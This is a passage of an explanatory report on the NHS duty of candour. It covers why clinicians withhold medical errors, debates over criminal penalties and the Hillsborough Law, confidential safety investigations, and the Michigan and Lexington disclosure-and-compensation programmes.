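The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints that patients could not resolve with the NHS. Its 2023 report on avoidable deaths, *Broken trust*, described cases in which providers had not followed the duty and urged the government to look into this. Rob Behrens, then the Ombudsman, concluded that the duty "is not always implemented as it should be". His office sees cases that went badly enough for somebody to pursue a complaint, so its files can show that breaches happen but not how common they are.

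The Professional Standards Authority drew on public inquiries to argue that a lack of candour remains a significant problem. Several of its examples, including Bristol and Mid Staffordshire, concern care from before the duty took effect in 2014, so they cannot be used to judge whether it works. The Birth Trauma Inquiry, which a group of MPs and peers ran in 2024, is more relevant because it examined current maternity care. It found that the duty "is not being applied effectively". The Thirlwall Inquiry, which reported in September 2026, also found failures of candour at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and later.

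### The case for the duty

Defenders of the duty can point to changes in how hospitals run themselves. After the CQC penalised Royal Cornwall, the trust's new leaders improved staff training, appointed "Duty of Candour Champions" and had the board oversee compliance. In the call for evidence, one organisation described a specialist candour lead whose job includes catching misclassified incidents.

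A list of fines also understates the pressure on providers. HCR Law warns its clients that a breach can damage a provider's inspection rating for leadership and contribute to an overall rating of "requires improvement". Hospital managers may well care more about a published rating than about a £1,250 fine. The firm believes healthcare organisations are now taking the duty seriously, although it sells advice on complying with it.

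Perhaps the strongest point in the duty's favour is that families can now expect to be told what went wrong. When the trust at Stafford kept a consultant's opinion from John Moore-Robinson's family, no clear legal duty required it to volunteer the information. Ten years after his death, a baby's family in Bradford waited three months for an explanation. The CQC treated the wait as a breach in its own right and stressed that the penalty had nothing to do with the quality of the baby's care. Even the angry respondents to the call for evidence judged providers by a standard that had not existed in law before.

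This evidence makes it plausible that the duty has led some hospitals to tell patients things they would once have kept quiet. It is much weaker evidence of how many patients have benefited. Training and board oversight are meant to produce candour, but a hospital can have both while its wards still misclassify incidents.

### The government's review

The call for evidence was part of a review that the previous government announced on 6 December 2023. The department published the responses in November 2024 without making a final decision. By then the Infected Blood Inquiry had recommended extending the duty to individual NHS leaders, and a new government had promised a "Hillsborough Law" with a duty of candour for all public officials. Ministers were also starting a consultation on regulating NHS managers, which asked whether managers should be accountable for making sure their organisations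 comply with the duty.

In October 2025 the government was still finalising the review, according to *Mental Health Services* (Ahmed, 2025), another written answer to Parliament. Ahmed said the aim was for providers and their leaders to act on the duty consistently and for the CQC to enforce it effectively. As of December 2026, three years after the review was announced, the government does not appear to have published its final response.

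## Why clinicians held back, and whether punishing individuals would help

Although the English duty binds hospitals, a hospital often learns of an error only because a staff member admits it. Nearly all doctors say they would tell a patient about a serious mistake, but when researchers ask them exactly what they would say, many do not mention the mistake.

### What doctors tell patients

The American physician Thomas Gallagher and colleagues ran 13 focus groups with 52 patients and 46 physicians for *Patients' and Physicians' Attitudes Regarding the Disclosure of Medical Errors* (2003). The patients wanted to be told about every harmful error, why it happened and how the hospital would prevent another, and they wanted an apology. The physicians agreed that patients should know about harmful errors, but they chose their words carefully, describing the injury and often avoiding saying that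 anybody had made a mistake. A doctor speaking this way might tell the man in the morphine case that his breathing had slowed overnight, as can happen with morphine.

Gallagher's team surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada for *Choosing Your Words Carefully* (2006) to measure how common it was to hold back, which focus groups cannot show. Each doctor read about one error, such as an insulin overdose or a sponge left inside a surgical patient, and picked the statements closest to what they would say. Although 98% supported disclosing serious errors, only 42% would state outright that an error had occurred. Most of the rest (56% of all the doctors) would mention the injury but not the error. About a fifth would volunteer nothing about the cause.

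Doctors seem to do much the same after real events. Rani Elwy and colleagues surveyed 67 surgeons at three US veterans' hospitals for *Surgeons' Disclosures of Clinical Adverse Events* (2016). More than 90% of those who answered had explained to the patient why the event happened, but only 55% had discussed whether it was preventable.

Some doctors don't tell patients about serious errors. Lauris Kaldjian and colleagues surveyed 538 doctors and medical students for *Disclosing Medical Errors to Patients* (2007). Among the qualified doctors, 93% said they would disclose an error that caused major harm. Only 5% had ever disclosed one, probably mostly because few had made one. But 4% admitted to having concealed one, so concealment was nearly as common as disclosure among the few who reported such an error. The true rate of concealment may be higher, since doctors who hide a mistake from a patient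 may also hide it in a survey.

### Fear of lawsuits

Doctors often mention fear of being sued, and it does keep some of them from disclosing mistakes. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 1,891 American physicians for a 2012 article in *Health Affairs*. About a fifth said that in the previous year they had not fully disclosed a mistake because they feared a lawsuit.

Several findings suggest that this fear is not the main cause. Canadian doctors work in a much less litigious system than American doctors, but the two groups had similar attitudes to disclosure in Gallagher's survey. In Kaldjian's survey, doctors with experience of malpractice litigation were no less willing to disclose than the others. Patients at the veterans' hospitals have to sue the federal government rather than the surgeon, yet many of those surgeons still avoided discussing whether what happened was preventable. The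 NHS has also paid for negligence claims against its hospital doctors and nurses since 1990, so the nurse in the morphine case does not risk her savings by telling the patient about the wrong dose.

The hospital does risk losing money to claims, and its lawyers and managers may advise clinicians with that in mind. It therefore matters to the hospital whether disclosure leads to more claims, even if clinicians also worry about other things.

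### The Studdert model

By the early 2000s many advocates of disclosure argued, with some evidence, that honesty would reduce litigation. For *Why Do People Sue Doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent and colleagues surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action in Britain, and found that many wanted honesty and an explanation as well as money. Amy Witman and colleagues (1996) asked 149 American patients to imagine that a doctor had made a mistake. The patients were more likely to say they would sue if the doctor had not acknowledged it.

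Neither study included patients who were unaware that something had gone wrong, as most injured patients are. Vincent's claimants already knew or suspected it, and the researchers had told Witman's patients. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) compared about 30,000 hospital records from New York with malpractice claims and identified 280 patients whom negligent care had injured. Only eight of them had filed a claim. Some of the others presumably knew about the negligence and chose not to sue, but many would not have known about it.

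David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues built their model in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (2007) around these silent patients. Disclosure may calm some patients who would otherwise have sued, but it may also prompt claims from others who would never have done so. The second group is far larger, so even a weak effect on it can outweigh a strong effect on the first.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that *N* patients are injured and a share *s* of them would sue without any disclosure. Disclosure deters a share *d* of those people and prompts a share *p* of everybody else. The number of claims after disclosure is then

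*N* × [*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)*p*]

and claims rise whenever (1 − *s*)*p* is greater than *sd*. With invented round numbers close to the New York ones, 30 patients out of 1,000 would sue if nobody told them anything. If disclosure persuades half of them not to, 15 claims disappear. But 970 patients were not going to sue, and if only 2% of them now do so, about 19 new claims replace the 15. If 5% do so, the total more than doubles, to about 64. Even if disclosure satisfied every one of the original 30, it would take only 30 new claimants to cancel the gain.

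Studdert's team used earlier studies to estimate the number of severe injuries and the existing rate of claims, and asked experts to predict how patients would react to disclosure. They ran the calculation many times to allow for uncertainty in these figures. The model gave a 95% chance that claims would rise, a 60% chance that they would at least double and a 33% chance that they would at least triple.

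The logic is sound, but the size of the predicted rise depends on *p*, which nobody had measured, so the experts were guessing. The model also dealt with disclosure alone, whereas a hospital that offers fair compensation at the same meeting gives the patient less reason to hire a lawyer. Claims data from hospitals that combined the two are much better than the model predicted (see the next section).

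Studdert and colleagues did not think their forecast was a reason to keep patients ignorant. Some of the additional claims would come from patients who were injured by negligent care and had a right to compensation. Those claims would cost the hospital money, but they are an intended result of the duty.

### Fear of discipline

Even when her employer pays for any lawsuit, a clinician who admits an error can lose her job or her registration or, very rarely, go to prison. In a 2018 survey of almost 8,000 doctors by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, 55% worried that they would be unfairly blamed for errors caused by pressure and failings in their workplace. In the 2024 NHS Staff Survey, only about six in ten respondents agreed that their organisation treats staff involved in an error fairly.

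Tom Bourne and colleagues surveyed 7,926 doctors about the effects of complaints (*BMJ Open*, 2015). About 17% of doctors with a current or recent complaint reported moderate to severe depression, compared with 9.5% of those who had never had one. Most said they had begun to practise more defensively, for example by ordering extra tests. Only about one in nine of the doctors invited took part, and those with bad experiences may have been keener to answer. But a doctor deciding whether to speak up will have heard such stories from colleagues and may not consider whether they are typical.

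Two prosecutions did a lot to spread this fear. In one, a jury convicted a junior doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, of gross negligence manslaughter after Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011. When the General Medical Council persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018, many doctors believed that the prosecution had used private notes in which she reflected on her mistakes. The Medical Protection Society, which had represented her, said the jury never saw them. The Court of Appeal restored her to the register that August, but some doctors had already said they would stop writing honest reflections.

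RaDonda Vaught, the nurse in the American case, did what a duty of candour would require. In December 2017, she gave a 75-year-old patient in Tennessee a drug that paralyses the muscles instead of a sedative, and she admitted the error to her colleagues straight away. The patient died, and in 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide. She received three years' probation. Her hospital had not reported the error to the state as it should have, and prosecutors did not charge it. Anyone who followed the trial could conclude that the nurse had been more honest than the hospital and had been punished more harshly.

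### Shame, doubt and lack of training

Errors also distress the people who make them. Reema Harrison and colleagues surveyed British physicians for *Doctors' Experiences of Adverse Events in Secondary Care* (2014). Of 1,463 who had been involved in an adverse event or a near miss, 74% reported stress, 60% slept badly and 63% lost confidence in their work. Amy Waterman and colleagues (2007) found similar effects among more than 3,000 American and Canadian doctors. Only 10% of those doctors thought healthcare organisations supported them adequately afterwards.

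Shame does not always keep clinicians silent. In Gallagher's 2006 survey, doctors who felt responsible for an imagined error said they would disclose more about it. A nurse who cannot sleep after making an error may find it a relief to tell the patient, or she may avoid his room. Support from a colleague could help her tell him, and a threat of punishment seems unlikely to help.

Clinicians often do not know whether an error caused the harm. Elderly patients can become drowsy and breathe poorly after a hip operation for several reasons, and the nurse in the morphine case could honestly wonder how much her extra 5 milligrams mattered. Under the professional guidance, she should still speak and be clear about what is uncertain. But doubt can also be an excuse for saying nothing. Half of the doctors in Gallagher's survey read about an error that the patient would probably notice, and 51% of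 them would have called it an error. Of the doctors who read about a less obvious error, 32% would have done so. Patients were therefore less likely to hear about errors they could not discover for themselves.

Andrew White and colleagues (2008) asked 889 American medical students and junior doctors about obstacles to disclosure. Of these, 59% thought a patient might not understand the explanation, 42% thought a patient might not want to know, and 33% mentioned the risk of a lawsuit. Only a third had received any training in disclosure, and 92% wanted some. The patients in Gallagher's focus groups had asked for the information that many of these trainees thought patients might not want. Training could correct that belief fairly cheaply, but it would not help doctors who know what to say and are afraid to say it.

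### Pressure from managers

Sometimes clinicians are willing to speak but their managers obstruct them. At Stafford, the trust's head of legal services asked a consultant to remove his criticism from a report for the coroner. The Thirlwall Inquiry found something similar on a larger scale at the Countess of Chester Hospital. Its report, published on 15 September 2026, includes a chapter on candour.

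Juries convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse at the hospital, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others in 2015 and 2016. Lady Justice Thirlwall examined how the hospital and its regulators responded as deaths on the neonatal unit rose and consultants began to suspect deliberate harm. She did not re-examine the convictions. According to Ham's (2026) summary of her findings in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, the chief executive, medical director and nursing director would not take the consultants' concerns seriously and acted to protect the hospital's reputation.

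The parents knew almost nothing of this. The Herald reported that the parents of two triplets who died on successive days in June 2016 learned of the rise in the unit's death rate only when the police contacted them a year later. They learned only at the trial in 2023 that the hospital had moved Letby off the unit soon after their sons died. The Health Secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that the trust had also shared information with outside experts without asking for the parents' consent (Department of Health and Social Care, *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry*, 2026). Thirlwall called it "reprehensible" that parents had gone uninformed for years.

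The statutory duty of candour was in force throughout these events. Rob Behrens, the former Ombudsman, gave evidence to the inquiry in December 2024. Pilling (2024) reported it under the headline *Duty of candour in NHS ‘does not work and needs urgent review’*.

The case involves suspected murder, so it is weak evidence about why a nurse might hide an ordinary mistake such as a wrong dose. It is better evidence about institutions, because the consultants raised their suspicions inside the hospital and the families still heard nothing.

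### Whether to make concealment a crime

In 2013, Robert Francis proposed criminal offences for individuals who obstructed the duty or misled patients. The judge John O'Hara chaired Northern Ireland's inquiry into deaths related to hyponatraemia, a dangerously low level of sodium in the blood that can follow if a patient receives too much of the wrong intravenous fluid. He investigated the deaths of five children and concluded in January 2018 that four were avoidable. He also found that doctors and managers had been evasive with some of the families for years. He went further than Francis, recommending a statutory duty of candour for healthcare organisations and everyone who works for them, with criminal liability for breaching it and for obstructing anyone else trying to fulfil it.

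Supporters of individual liability argue that gentler methods have had enough time to work. Professional codes have required honesty for many years. A fine on an NHS trust comes out of public money, so the person who decided to keep quiet pays nothing. Bill Kirkup led an investigation into baby deaths at Morecambe Bay, which reported in 2015. He told PoliticsHome that four years after that report, the same trust was mistreating another baby's family, and he urged people not to believe anyone who said the existing duty was working.

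The government rejected an individual offence in 2013, partly because it worried about creating a culture of fear. Don Berwick, an American patient-safety expert who advised it that year, thought criminal sanctions should be extremely rare and mainly deter wilful or reckless neglect. When Northern Ireland's health department consulted on O'Hara's proposals in 2021, the British Medical Association's branch there opposed criminal sanctions for individuals on similar grounds.

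Lawyers have not agreed either. *When Things Go Wrong*, a report by a working party of the law-reform charity JUSTICE, considered a wider duty of candour for public authorities. Some members thought criminal offences were essential to enforce the duty, while others were unconvinced. They agreed that the duty should respect the privilege against self-incrimination, a person's right not to supply evidence of their own crime. In a clinical duty, that privilege could let clinicians stay silent about the worst errors, which are the most likely to lead to a manslaughter charge. Without it, however, the law could force a nurse to risk prosecution for her mistake by threatening to prosecute her for staying silent.

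No study appears to have compared disclosure before and after a country made it a crime for individual clinicians to conceal errors. The argument therefore rests on how people are likely to behave, and there are good reasons to doubt that the threat of prosecution would make a frightened nurse speak up. It would work only if she thought somebody might find out, and patients seldom do. A penalty can also make a short silence permanent, because a nurse who says nothing at first and feels guilty days later would have to confess to a crime as well as an error. And a criminal offence would not teach anybody how to tell a patient about an error.

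Penalties are easier to justify against people who stop others from speaking up. An executive who tells consultants to keep quiet is usually not in shock, has time to take advice, and leaves emails and witnesses behind. O'Hara's offence of obstruction would apply to that executive without making the nurse's position worse, but it would not help where nobody speaks up to begin with.

David Dalton and Norman Williams preferred to put pressure on the organisation. In a recommendation published by the Royal College of Surgeons of England, they wanted breaches of the duty to be punished in ways that damaged the provider's reputation, which they expected to have more force than changes to its insurance cover. Managers do care about reputation, but the executives at Chester were trying to protect it. A sanction that makes exposure more painful also gives managers more reason to avoid exposure, unless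 concealment is likely to fail.

Thirlwall's report has strengthened the case for holding individuals to account. Lowden's *Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) lists the NHS's "no blame" culture among the wider failings that Thirlwall identified. The NHS has long encouraged staff to report errors by looking for faults in the system before faults in the person. Bevan Brittan's *Has the NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026) interprets the inquiry as a warning that some organisations have become reluctant to hold anyone responsible, but not as a call to return to punishment.

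Her recommendations are narrower than that debate suggests. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* include a one-page protocol, due by the end of March 2027, for managers who hear that a healthcare professional may have deliberately harmed a patient. Managers must act on any concern raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. Hospital contracts would require staff to follow the protocol. Other proposals would stop managers dismissed by one NHS body for serious misconduct from moving to another. These proposals do not call for harsher treatment of staff who make mistakes, such as a nurse who misreads an ampoule.

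### The Hillsborough Law

Parliament is close to creating criminal penalties for a lack of candour, though mostly for silence towards investigators. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which would introduce them, is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at Sheffield's Hillsborough football stadium that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

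The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a "duty of candour and assistance" that applies to public authorities and officials at inquests and public inquiries. Anyone who may hold relevant information, or whose own acts may be relevant, must tell the investigation without waiting for a request. The investigation can then direct that person to provide evidence. Failing to comply can be a crime. A separate offence covers officials who intentionally or recklessly mislead the public when they know or ought to know that their conduct is seriously improper. It could carry up to two years in prison, according to a House of Lords speech reproduced by Westminster Brief.

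In the morphine case, none of this would require anyone to talk to the patient. He survived, so there is no inquest, and one wrong dose will not lead to a public inquiry. If he had died and a coroner had opened an investigation, the hospital and the nurse would have to disclose what they knew about the double dose. At Stafford, the bill would have obliged the trust to volunteer the consultant's opinion to the coroner unless the document was legally privileged.

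Two other provisions bring the bill closer to everyday care. Public authorities would have to adopt a code of ethics that includes duties of candour and sets out the consequences of breaking it. Ministers could also extend the criminal duty to other kinds of investigation. In *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the MP Valerie Vaz lists serious healthcare incidents, major maternity reviews and key ombudsman investigations among the government's planned additions. A hospital would then owe candour to many more of those investigating its failures. Whether the family heard the results would still depend on Regulation 20 and the investigators.

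The House of Commons approved the bill on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute about whether it should cover the intelligence services. The government eventually agreed that it should, with a secure process for sensitive information. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but progress has been slower. The current version, dated 21 October on the UK Parliament's page *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), contains the Lords' committee changes. As of 5 December 2026, the bill still had to pass report stage and third reading in the Lords. The Commons must then consider the Lords' amendments before the bill can become law. According to ExecProsec's campaign page, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a vote is expected on 7 December on whether the offence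 of misleading the public should also cover MPs and peers.

### Confidential safety investigations

The opposite remedy for fear is to promise staff that nobody will use their words against them. Aviation accident investigators have long worked roughly this way. England adopted the idea for healthcare in the Health and Care Act 2022, which established the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). Since October 2023 it has investigated safety problems across the health service without assigning blame. Its investigators must keep what witnesses tell them confidential, an arrangement officials call a "safe space", and they commit a crime if they disclose it without authority. The High Court can order disclosure, but only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations, including the risk that witnesses will stop talking.

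Suppose HSSIB examines opioid errors across the country and interviews the nurse. She explains that the ward was short of staff, that she had skipped the second check, and that her manager had told her not to make a fuss about it. The investigators may learn something that will protect thousands of patients, but the man she injured cannot see the interview.

The charity Action against Medical Accidents has objected for years that such secrecy contradicts the duty of candour. In strict legal terms it does not, because the safe space protects what the nurse told the investigators and not the underlying facts. Her hospital still has to tell the patient everything it knows. But if she has told only HSSIB about the skipped check or the manager's remark, the hospital may not know about them, so in practice the patient may not find out either.

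Parliament has limited the conflict mainly by not applying the safe space to investigations meant to give one family answers. An early draft of the law would have let hospital trusts run safe-space investigations into their own incidents, but the government dropped the plan after a parliamentary committee objected in 2018. Ministers also did not apply the safe space to the individual cases of serious harm in childbirth that HSSIB's predecessor investigated, because the families were to receive the reports. This division is sensible, since a national study of opioid errors can do without names, but the man with the new hip wants to know what happened to him.

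The division may become harder to maintain. In July 2025, a review of patient-safety bodies by Penny Dash, a doctor and health-service manager, recommended moving HSSIB into the CQC. The nurse would then be speaking in confidence to part of the organisation that can prosecute her hospital for not telling the patient.

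## Disclosure with an offer of compensation at Lexington and Michigan

An English hospital that has seriously harmed a patient must explain and apologise, but it does not have to offer money. A veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, began explaining, apologising and offering compensation in 1987, and the University of Michigan's hospitals followed in 2001. American hospitals now call such schemes communication-and-resolution programmes. Many lawyers and insurers expected them to be ruinously expensive, and the claims records from Lexington and Michigan were the first real evidence of whether they were.

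### The veterans' hospital in Lexington

The Lexington hospital belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. After losing two major malpractice cases in the mid-1980s, the hospital set up a small team to prepare for lawsuits by reviewing incidents that might lead to them. According to *John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety Awards. Advocacy* (2002), the team discovered in one such review that a medication error had killed a patient. The family would probably never have found out, but the team decided to tell them exactly what had happened, even though this gave them grounds to sue.

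The hospital then made this its policy. *How Medical Apology Programs Harm Patients* (Teninbaum, 2011) describes the procedure. When the risk management committee found that malpractice had injured a patient, it invited the patient to a meeting, where the doctor explained what had happened, expressed regret and answered questions. The hospital could offer corrective treatment, help with a claim for disability benefits, or money. KevinMD's *Disclosure and offer* recounts that risk managers recommended beforehand that patients find a lawyer, whom they could bring to the meeting. The hospital therefore gave up the advantage of negotiating with patients who did not know what their claims were worth.

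Kraman and Hamm (1999) published the hospital's results in *Risk management*, comparing its malpractice payments from 1990 to 1996 with those of 35 similar veterans' hospitals. Lexington had paid less than all but six of them, according to California Healthline's *MEDICAL MISTAKES*. Kraman and Hamm called the payments "moderate". They also estimated that fighting a single malpractice case cost the government $250,000, whereas the new procedure needed only a lawyer, a paralegal and a few other staff.

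These results come from one hospital, and a low total is little guide to what individual patients received, because it could consist of many small payments or a few large ones. Sceptics also doubted that the approach would work in private hospitals, where patients can sue the doctors themselves.

### How Michigan responds to an injury

The University of Michigan Health System had insured itself since 1985. Boothman, Imhoff and Campbell (2012), in *Nurturing a Culture of Patient Safety and Achieving Lower Malpractice Risk*, describe its approach before 2001 as "deny and defend". Outside trial lawyers contested the vast majority of claims, including those of patients the hospital had injured, and the committees that could approve a settlement usually saw a case just before the trial. Most cases then settled, even some in which the hospital had treated the patient properly.

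Richard Boothman had spent 22 years defending doctors and hospitals in court when the University of Michigan asked him to help fill a job. ENTtoday (2015) reported that he outlined a different approach, unaware that Lexington already had a similar one. Under Boothman's approach, the hospital would pay quickly and fairly when unreasonable care caused an injury, defend its staff when the care was reasonable or did no harm, and use what it learned to prevent further injuries.

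Suppose the man who received a double dose of morphine had been a patient at Michigan. The nurse fills in an online form, which goes to the risk management office. The office also hears about injuries from patients, families and their lawyers. The number of reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though the possibility of an admission of fault might have discouraged staff from reporting. The reports include near misses and general concerns, so the rise does not mean injuries increased sixfold.

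A risk manager with a clinical background interviews the staff. Somebody also speaks to the patient early on, mainly to listen and to tell him when to expect answers. Boothman and colleagues advise sharing facts but not speculation, because a hospital can rarely retract an admission and loses credibility if a denial turns out to be wrong.

Clinicians in the relevant field then judge the care, with outside reviewers if necessary. In *Harmful clinical outcomes, medical malpractice litigation and the Michigan Model* (2025), a presentation to New Mexico legislators, Boothman said that a defence lawyer asks whether the hospital could defend the case, while Michigan's reviewers ask whether the care met the hospital's own expectations. Care can fail Michigan's test even if a jury might have excused it, and giving twice the prescribed dose plainly fails it. The reviewers must also decide whether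 the overdose caused the patient's four extra days in hospital, because he gets compensation only if unreasonable care caused an injury.

If the reviewers conclude that it did, the hospital tells him so, apologises and discusses compensation with him and any lawyer he has. Economists and care planners estimate what he has lost and what he will need. The hospital also considers what a court might award, since a much lower offer could look like an attempt to buy him off. If the reviewers cannot reach a clear answer, the hospital may look for a compromise.

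The English duty applies regardless of fault. At Michigan, fault determines whether a patient gets money, but the patient is offered an explanation either way. If the reviewers think the care was reasonable, the hospital still offers to meet the patient and go through their findings, often with one of the clinicians who provided the care. Many patients drop the matter at that point.

The hospital goes to court against those who do not. It refuses to pay groundless claims just to be rid of them, partly because such payments demoralise staff and encourage more claims. The University of Michigan Health System's *Michigan Model* describes seven cases that the hospital took to court between August 2001 and September 2002. The hospital won six and had to pay $150,000 in the other, where the patient had demanded $550,000 before the trial. Including legal fees, the seven cases cost it $470,000. Accepting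 the lowest demand in each would have cost about $2.5 million.

Clinicians also get some protection. The hospital generally settles in its own name, so an individual doctor's name rarely appears in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments. In a 2007 survey of the medical staff, 98% approved of the new approach, and 55% called it a significant factor in their decision to stay. Boothman, who reported these figures, now works as an adviser to hospitals on such programmes.

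### What happened to claims and costs

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) evaluated the programme in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*. They examined 1,131 claims made between July 1995 and September 2007. They counted any request for compensation as a claim, including one that began when the hospital disclosed an injury, but left out small goodwill payments to patients without lawyers. They mainly compared the six years before the programme began in July 2001 with the period after February 2003, when it was fully running.

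| Monthly average | Before | After | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.95) |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.58) |
| All other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 (0.52 to 1.14) |
| Total liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.66) |
| Compensation to patients | $16.64 | $6.90 | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.67) |
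| Legal costs | $2.26 | $0.88 | 0.39 (0.22 to 0.67) |

An encounter is an outpatient visit or a hospital discharge. A rate ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one. The rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52, which gives a ratio of 0.64, a fall of 36%. Because the number of claims varies by chance from month to month, the true fall could plausibly have been as large as 56% or as small as 5% (confidence interval for the ratio, 0.44 to 0.95).

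The evidence of a fall is much stronger for lawsuits, where the smallest drop in the interval is 42%. The interval for other claims includes 1, so those claims may not have fallen.

The hospital also resolved claims faster. The median time from report to resolution fell by about five months, from 1.36 years to 0.95. After adjusting for differences such as the patient's age, the hazard ratio was 1.27 (1.11 to 1.45), which means that at any given moment an open claim was about 27% more likely to close than before the programme.

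The Studdert model predicted that claims would rise, but at Michigan they did not. Kachalia and colleagues counted claims rather than disclosure conversations, and the hospital's records did not separate claims started by patients from those the hospital started by disclosing an injury. The study therefore does not show how many patients learned of an error they would otherwise have missed.

The number of patients who received compensation also fell, from about 53 a year to 32. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that this might raise concerns that staff were not disclosing every error. They also suggested more favourable explanations: there may have been fewer injuries, some patients may have been content with an honest apology, and the hospital had stopped paying claims it considered groundless. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

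### Why the study cannot show cause

Kachalia's team had no comparison group, so they could not tell what would have happened at Michigan after 2001 without the programme. Doctors' insurers across the state reported fewer and fewer claims from 2000 to 2007. The state had also passed a law in 1994 that capped some damages, set stricter rules for expert witnesses and made patients give notice before suing, which may have reduced claims for years afterwards. The hospital's results might therefore have improved even if it had kept denying and defending claims.

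The timing offers some support for the programme. The rate of new claims was flat in the six years before July 2001 and declined steadily afterwards. The hospital's actuaries had expected the rate to stay flat until 2008, but it was more than 25% lower than they forecast. Total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below their forecast. However, the actuaries based their forecast partly on the hospital's own past claims, so it is a poor substitute for a comparison with another hospital over the same years.

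Even if the programme caused the fall, parts of it other than disclosure may have been responsible. Michigan changed how it used lawyers, stopped paying weak claims and put more effort into preventing injuries, all within a few years. Kachalia told the Harvard Gazette (2010), in *Early action on medical errors cuts claims, costs*, that any of several factors, or a combination of them, might explain the results.

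Recent claims had less time to become lawsuits, which could have exaggerated the fall. But lawsuits still fell from 38.8 to 22.6 a year when the researchers assumed that every open claim would become one. It also matters less that Boothman co-wrote the study, because the researchers concluded only that a hospital can run such a programme without its claims and costs going up. The figures support that conclusion, though a statewide decline could have hidden an increase caused by disclosure.

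A later study of the hospital's gastroenterology department found the same pattern. Medical Economics, in *Medical error disclosure program cuts costs, claims*, reported 38 claims before the programme and 28 afterwards, although the department saw far more patients in the later period. The rate fell from about 16 claims per 100,000 encounters to 7. This study also compared the same health system before and after the programme, so it has the same weakness, which only later studies with comparison hospitals could address.

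### Whether patients got a fair deal

Michigan saved mainly on compensation rather than lawyers' fees. Its liability costs fell by $11.13 per $1,000 of revenue, and lower compensation accounted for $9.74 of that, or almost 90%. Some of the money would have gone to people with groundless claims. If some would also have gone to patients whom the hospital had injured, part of the savings came at their expense.

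Teninbaum, a law professor, thinks that disclosure-and-offer programmes work like "cooling the mark out", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the way a con artist soothes a victim who might otherwise complain. His main example is a case that Michigan itself had publicised. A 36-year-old mother of two reported a lump in her breast in 2003, and her doctor's office ordered no follow-up. Two years later she learned that she had cancer. The hospital estimated that her case should settle for between $2.6 million and $3.1 million. After an apology and a long meeting, she asked for $2 million, then $1.2 million, and eventually accepted $400,000.

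She said afterwards that she was "perfectly satisfied", and she had a lawyer throughout the negotiations. Her case may also be unusual. But in a 2007 survey of 52 Michigan lawyers who represent patients, 71% said they had settled cases with the hospital for less than they expected. In the same survey, 81% had lower costs, and some lawyers charge by the hour instead of taking a share of the payment when the hospital has admitted an error. A smaller settlement might therefore leave a patient no worse off. Kachalia and colleagues did not report what individual patients received, so whether this happened is unknown.

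The amount a court would award is a reasonable yardstick for a patient who has already hired a lawyer, but it is less useful for the morphine patient, who would never have claimed. Any fair offer leaves him better off than silence would. The same programme could pay people like him more than the old system did and people like the woman with cancer less.

Lexington's practice of recommending a lawyer would help both of them. Boothman told Teninbaum that Michigan had sometimes given patients that advice, but not routinely. A hospital that investigates its own error, judges its own fault and values the injury has a conflict of interest, however honest its staff are.

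### What may not transfer

Almost all the doctors at Michigan's hospitals are employees of the university's medical school, and the university's own insurance company covers both them and the hospital. One organisation can therefore decide to admit an error and pay for it. Many American hospitals rely on independent doctors with separate insurers, who may disagree about whose mistake it was. A doctor may also refuse a settlement that would put their name in the federal data bank.

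COPIC, an insurer that covers independent doctors in Colorado, designed a more limited scheme. As Teninbaum describes it, patients could receive up to $25,000 for medical expenses and $5,000 for lost time, whether or not anyone was at fault. The scheme excluded deaths, the most blatant errors, and patients who hired a lawyer or asked for money in writing. Payments without a written demand did not have to be reported to the data bank, which made it easier for doctors to take part. But patients became ineligible if they hired a lawyer for the legal advice that Lexington had recommended.

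Michigan law also helped. A patient who intends to sue must give six months' notice, and the hospital uses that time to investigate and talk with the patient. In a state without such a rule, a hospital may first learn of a dispute when it is sued.

As in Michigan, NHS hospitals in England employ most of their doctors, and the health service covers them against claims. But a hospital that wanted to apologise and offer compensation at the same meeting would need NHS Resolution to cooperate.

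Participants in six early American programmes, interviewed for *Communication-and-resolution programs* (2014), attributed the programmes' success partly to a strong champion inside the institution and to efforts to win over sceptical clinicians. Many of them favoured trying the approach in hospitals that do not control their own insurer. Boothman complains that hospitals often adopt only the convenient parts. Some will not offer compensation until a patient sues, and others will not approach patients who have not made a claim, which excludes anyone unaware of the error.

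## Later tests in Massachusetts and the state apology laws

Michigan's claims fell after it began disclosing errors and offering compensation, but researchers had no other hospitals to compare it with. In late 2012, hospitals in Massachusetts began a similar programme called Communication, Apology and Resolution (CARe), and researchers compared them with similar hospitals that had not joined. Most American states have a much simpler apology law, which keeps a doctor's apology out of court but does not require anyone to tell the patient anything.

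### How the Massachusetts programme works

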